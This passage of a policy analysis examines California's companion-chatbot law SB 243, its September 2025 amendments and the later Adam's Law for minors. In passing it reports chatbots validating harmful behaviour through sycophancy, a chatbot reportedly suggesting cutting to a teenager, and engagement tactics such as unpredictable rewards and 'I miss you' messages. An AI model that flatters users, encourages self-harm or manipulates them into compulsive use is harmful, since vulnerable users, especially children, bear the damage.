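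If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, as it must after notifying a parent of an imminent threat. These records could matter a great deal in court, where families need the chat logs to show what happened.

### Limits on what the chatbot may say

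Operators must take reasonable measures to ensure that chatbots do not encourage children to engage in self-harm, drinking, drug use, disordered eating or violence, or discourage them from taking breaks or telling an adult about a health or safety concern. These measures must also prevent chatbots from claiming to be human or conscious, expressing or simulating romantic interest, or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

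The rules on sexual content refer to "obscene matter" and "sexual abuse material", which TechNet described as meaningfully different standards from SB 243's "sexually explicit conduct". Obscenity is a narrow legal category, so some sexual text may fall outside it. The ban on simulated romance should cover much of that text, because sexual role-play with a companion usually involves pretending to be in a relationship. The phrase "reasonable measures" also remains, so the trade groups avoided the stricter duty in SB 300.

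The list also includes "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which will be hard to apply, but there is some evidence for targeting flattery. The Assembly committee cited a March 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. A single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Reminders to take a break don't address this, since the chatbot can go on flattering the user afterwards.

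### Audits and enforcement

Adam's Law restores the third-party audit that legislators dropped from SB 243. An outside auditor must examine an operator's compliance every two years. The operator must send a summary to the Attorney General and post a shorter one online. The Attorney General can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This will probably exclude many small companion apps.

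The statute contains two versions of the audit section. The second applies only if AB 1405, a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. CIO Dive reported in September that Newsom had signed the bill.

Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and their parents can also sue, but only for actual harm caused by violations of the rules on crisis steps, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and content limits. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Unlike SB 243, the law doesn't guarantee a minimum award.

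### What survives, and the six-month gap

The rest of SB 243 stays in force for users of every age: its definitions, the AI notice for people who might be misled, the suicide and self-harm protocol, the yearly report, the warning about minors, and the private right of action. The changes take effect in stages.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Section 22602(c) disappears, and operators must determine age or protect everyone |
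| July 1, 2027 | The time limits, crisis steps, content limits, risk assessments and advertising rules for children begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General to set up a public complaint system |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of large operators' existing chatbots |
| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

On a plain reading, from January 1 to June 30, 2027, neither law will require an operator to take measures against sexual images or to remind a child to take a break. Adam's Law sets no delayed date for deleting the old duties, but the sections containing the new ones all start on July 1. The closing provisions, which cover public access to audit records, severability and the reimbursement of local agencies, don't keep the old duties in force until then.

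The choice between determining age and protecting everyone doesn't fill the gap, because those protections won't be in effect yet. In February, an operator could learn from an age signal that a user is under 13 and still have no duties to that child beyond those it has to an adult.

It is unclear whether legislators intended this. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of rules for minors, and the final Senate analysis says the Assembly's amendments struck "overlapping provisions from existing law". But the two sets wouldn't have overlapped until July, so the early deletion looks like a drafting mistake. The Legislature could still correct it with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately.

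Operators that have already built the reminders and filters have little reason to remove them for six months. The gap matters more for lawsuits, because a family whose child is harmed in that period can't rely on either set of rules. Adam's Law also has no clause preserving claims over 2026 breaches of the deleted duties, so an operator might argue that the deletion ended those claims too.

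## How the bill was amended, and whether it was weakened

Padilla and the Assembly amended SB 243 five times in 2025. The amendments of March 24, March 28, April 21 and July 3 mostly strengthened the bill. The cuts that former supporters complained about all came on September 4, six days before the Assembly passed the bill.

### From January to July

The bill Padilla introduced on January 30 was about children. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)* (2025) describes it as regulating platforms used by minors by limiting unpredictable rewards and requiring regular reminders that the chatbot is artificial. Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed the bill on February 3 and particularly liked its reporting requirement, which it thought would show the public how much harm chatbots were doing.

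By March 24 the duties covered users of any age. At that point the bill defined a chatbot as "a virtual character" that could hold an open-ended conversation and seemed to have its own personality, and it required reminders only "periodically". The California Legislature's March 28 text introduced the definition of a companion chatbot that is now law. It also required a reminder at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. The new definition probably made the bill more likely to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, which isn't obviously a virtual character but can meet a social need.

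Operators still had to send their yearly reports to the Department of Health Care Services, and the bill didn't tell the department what to do with them. In April the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested finding a different recipient and making clear that auditors had to be independent. On April 21 Padilla redirected the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention and required the office to publish the data. On July 3 he added the word "independent" and required operators to post a free summary of each audit.

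BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025) lists these four rounds as the author's own amendments in committee. The September changes came on the Assembly floor after the last committee vote, so no committee held a hearing on the final text.

### What changed on September 4

Just before the September amendments, the bill still included the limit on rewards, the notices for everyone, the audits and the counts, according to an Assembly floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The table compares that version with the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

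| Subject | July 3 version | September 4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Variable rewards and encouraging more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No limit |
| AI notice | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For people who might be misled; for known minors, always and every three hours |
| Third-party audits | Regular and independent, with a public summary | None |
| Yearly count | Times the operator detected suicidal ideation, and times a chatbot brought up suicide | Crisis referrals |
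| Start of reporting | No delayed date | July 1, 2027 |
| Exempt products | Customer service bots | Also some business tools, video game bots and voice assistants |
| Break reminder | None | Every three hours for known minors |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol | Responding to what users express | Also preventing the chatbot from producing such content |
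| Private right of action | Yes | Unchanged |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote that the Assembly's amendments to SB 243 "significantly narrow the requirements imposed by the bill". But legislators also added a provision for users known to be minors and extended the suicide and self-harm protocol to cover what the chatbot itself produces.

The private right of action was the most important provision to survive the amendments. Padilla told the Assembly Judiciary Committee in July that there had "to be a remedy here that is specific to this harm", even though he thought the state's courts were close to collapse, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). But people can sue only over duties the final law imposes. An adult who stays up every night because of an app's unpredictable rewards has no claim under SB 243, because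 the law doesn't restrict such rewards.

### Supporters withdraw

Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that had supported the bill, withdrew on September 7. Its executive director, Haworth (2025), in *SB 243*, gave Padilla four reasons:

- weaker protections, including fewer notices, a very low bar for keeping sexual content from children, and duties that depend on "actual knowledge" of a child's age, which operators can easily ignore;
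- exemptions for products such as video games and smart speakers;
- the loss of independent audits;
- the delay in reporting until July 2027.

Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew, according to Lima-Strong (2025), who obtained their letters and reported on them in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called AB 1064 "the bill that matters". His group was sponsoring AB 1064, so it had a reason to favor that bill. But in February the group had praised SB 243 for its reporting requirement, which legislators had just cut back.

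The pediatricians warned that the bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected, and that it risked becoming "an empty gesture" unless legislators restored key protections, including the audits. *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, a press release from Senator Padilla's office, provides some evidence for the first worry. It lists "preventing chatbots from exposing minors to sexual content" among the bill's guardrails and promises annual reporting on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation. But the law does not restrict most sexual text, and the only number in the yearly report is a count of crisis referrals.

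The official lists of supporters and opponents do not reliably show who supported the final text. The last Senate analysis, dated September 11, includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to a limit on rewards that the Assembly had deleted a week earlier. It lists the Computer & Communications Industry Association as an opponent, although CalMatters (2025) reported that the association supported the bill after the changes. It also quotes psychiatrists praising a count of suicidal ideation that was no longer in the bill. The foundation's objections to the protocol and the warning about minors still applied to the final text, at least in part.

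### How variable rewards work

If a companion app unlocks a new picture of the character after every tenth message, a user who has just received one knows that the next nine messages won't bring another, so this is an easy moment to stop. If the app instead unlocks pictures after 3 messages, then 17, then 6, any message could bring the next one, and there is never an obvious moment to stop. Slot machines keep people playing in the same way.

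SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The pediatricians wrote that such rewards could lead to compulsive use, especially among minors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of an unsolicited "I miss you" message. A lonely user may value such a message and can't predict when the next one will come.

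The same clause also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which is much broader. A chatbot that ends its answer with a question encourages a response, and so does a language tutor that suggests practicing every day.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the clause restricted speech and would therefore face strict scrutiny. The foundation wrote that addiction to chatbots was not clearly serious enough to justify restricting every user, "especially adults". The evidence before legislators was thin. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an *MIT Technology Review* article in which an OpenAI executive warned that AI could become "extremely addictive", but this warning was not evidence of how many people are addicted.

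The foundation was probably right about the ban on encouraging use, because an official would have to read the chatbot's messages to enforce it. Its case against the limit on unpredictable rewards is weaker. A rule about whether a picture arrives after 3 messages or 17 doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so a court might treat it as content neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. A message such as "I miss you" is a harder case, because its content makes it a reward.

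Legislators removed the whole clause limiting unpredictable rewards, although they could have kept it for known minors, as they did with the three-hour notices. This was arguably the largest cut, since no other part of the bill dealt directly with how apps keep people talking. Yet Haworth's four reasons don't include it, and neither floor analysis of the September text lists the removal in its summary of the changes or explains it.

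Adam's Law limits some of these techniques for children. It requires push notifications to be off by default, which should stop many "I miss you" messages, and restricts chatbots from discouraging breaks. SB 243 still places no limit on such techniques for adults.

### Notices, audits and counts

The loss of the three-hour notices matters less. Legislators had no good evidence that such reminders shorten sessions or prevent attachment, and someone who has chosen a virtual spouse on Replika already knows it is software. Children whose ages operators didn't know lost more, because under the July version they would have received the same notices as everyone else. Haworth was right about that. Her complaint about sexual content is less fair, since the July version had no rule on it and even a weak one was an improvement.

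The arguments for cutting the notices weren't strong either. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff thought the notices would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because courts are fairly lenient about required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. New York had enacted three-hour notices for every user that May, so companies operating in both states would have had to build them anyway. TechNet's point that people rarely mistake a general assistant for a human might have justified exempting those assistants, but the Assembly cut the notices for adults on companion apps too.

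The audits were a more serious loss. TechNet said they would add significant cost without making users much safer. The privacy committee's staff answered that audits ensure companies "aren't grading their own homework". That is persuasive, though the bill didn't specify how often "regular" audits had to happen. Its only requirement for the contents of the suicide and self-harm protocol was a crisis referral, so an auditor might have confirmed that an operator sent referrals without judging how well the protocol worked.

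In a second floor analysis, the California Legislature (2025) described the September amendments as replacing audits with self-reporting. This description is generous, because the July version already required both, and the amendments dropped the audit requirement and kept self-reporting. Adam's Law will require audits of its protections for children, but SB 243's duties toward adults still have no required audit.

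The audits would have supplemented the public counts. Suppose an operator detects suicidal ideation 900 times in a year and sends 600 crisis referrals. The July version would have required it to report the 900 detections publicly, whereas the final law requires it to report the 600 referrals. Readers could not tell from either number alone that 300 referrals were missing, but an auditor with access to the operator's data could have found the gap.

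The count of times a chatbot brought up suicide was even more useful because it measured the product's own behavior. The Senate Judiciary Committee described a Texas case in which a Character.AI chatbot reportedly suggested cutting to a 17-year-old boy as a way to cope with sadness. The deleted count covered only suicide, so it might have missed that conversation, but it would have included similar ones about suicide. The yearly report required by the final bill has no figure for anything a chatbot brings up first. Adam's Law leaves that report unchanged, so it doesn't restore either count.

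Only this cut has a documented reason that predates it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought that counting suicidal conversations might raise a similar problem, although SB 243 required much less and served a clearly compelling interest. The staff reported that Padilla wanted to refine the section, and he told the committee he would keep working on free-speech concerns.

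The replacement may not have reduced the bill's legal risk much. Operators now have to report their protocols for removing and responding to suicidal content, and a company could argue that these are editorial policies like the ones in *X Corp.* Requiring a count of conversations is arguably less like that case than requiring a description of a company's rules.

### The exemptions and the delay

Haworth's objection to the new exemptions is weaker than it looks, because a smart speaker or video game character generally loses its exemption once it can act like a companion. Many products that remain exempt probably wouldn't have met the definition of a companion chatbot anyway. However, companies could still argue in court that an exemption covers their product.

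She had a better case on the delay. The July version didn't postpone the reports, so the first would probably have been due in 2026. Under the final law, the public has to wait until at least July 2027 for the 2026 figures. The Department of Public Health had told legislators that its existing employees could handle the reports, so a lack of state staff doesn't explain the delay.

### Who asked for the changes

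The trade groups had asked for several of these cuts in writing. They objected to the audits and the yearly reports, and they called repeated notices unnecessary for general-purpose models. Lima-Strong reported that several industry groups backed SB 243 after "securing significant concessions". Two people told him anonymously that Padilla's side had made the recent amendments in consultation with Newsom's office. Padilla confirmed that he had been working "very collaboratively" with the governor's office, which declined to comment on the bill.

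This shows that industry and the governor's office both took part in the negotiations, but not who proposed any particular deletion. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, blamed "dirty tricks" by tech groups when her organization dropped its support, but Lima-Strong's reporting doesn't substantiate that. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense Media. Those figures cover other bills too and end two months before the September amendments.

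The amended bill also fell well short of what the industry wanted. It still covered general-purpose models and allowed private lawsuits. TechNet still had "concerns with its approach", and the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto the bill because it might lead to lawsuits.

### The case for accepting a narrower bill

Padilla told Lima-Strong that he would have liked the strongest possible protections, but that there would be none without the governor's signature. He also wanted something that could be working by January. A veto was a real risk, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, in 2024. He also vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243.

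But Newsom's veto of AB 1064 is weak evidence of what he would have done with the July version of SB 243, because AB 1064 might have kept minors off chatbots altogether and SB 243 would not have. He accepted third-party audits a year later in Adam's Law, though by then OpenAI was supporting the bill. Padilla may have judged the governor correctly, but the public evidence doesn't show which provisions, if any, would have kept Newsom from signing.

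Cost is a better argument for the smallest operators, since an independent audit could be a heavy expense for a two-person company. Legislators could have exempted small companies in 2025 and kept the audits for large ones, which is roughly what they did in 2026.

Some supporters continued to back the bill after it was amended. In July the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, had praised it for reducing tactics that could lead to addiction, notifying users frequently, and setting up a crisis protocol. Only the protocol still applied to all users in the final version, but the coalition thanked Padilla when the bill passed and urged Newsom to sign it quickly. Megan Garcia cared most about the protocol. After the signing, in a statement from Senator Padilla's office, she welcomed a law that requires companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts.

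Haworth went further than the other critics and called the bill "worse than doing nothing", according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill*. The best evidence for her view is that SB 243 was later used to argue against stronger bills: Newsom cited it when he vetoed AB 1064, and trade groups opposed SB 300 in 2026 partly on the grounds that SB 243 was too new to judge. But Newsom's main objection to AB 1064 was its breadth, which he could have raised without SB 243, and California passed the stronger Adam's Law less than a year after he signed SB 243. SB 243 also required operators to maintain a crisis protocol in 2026 and let people sue if they were injured by the lack of one.
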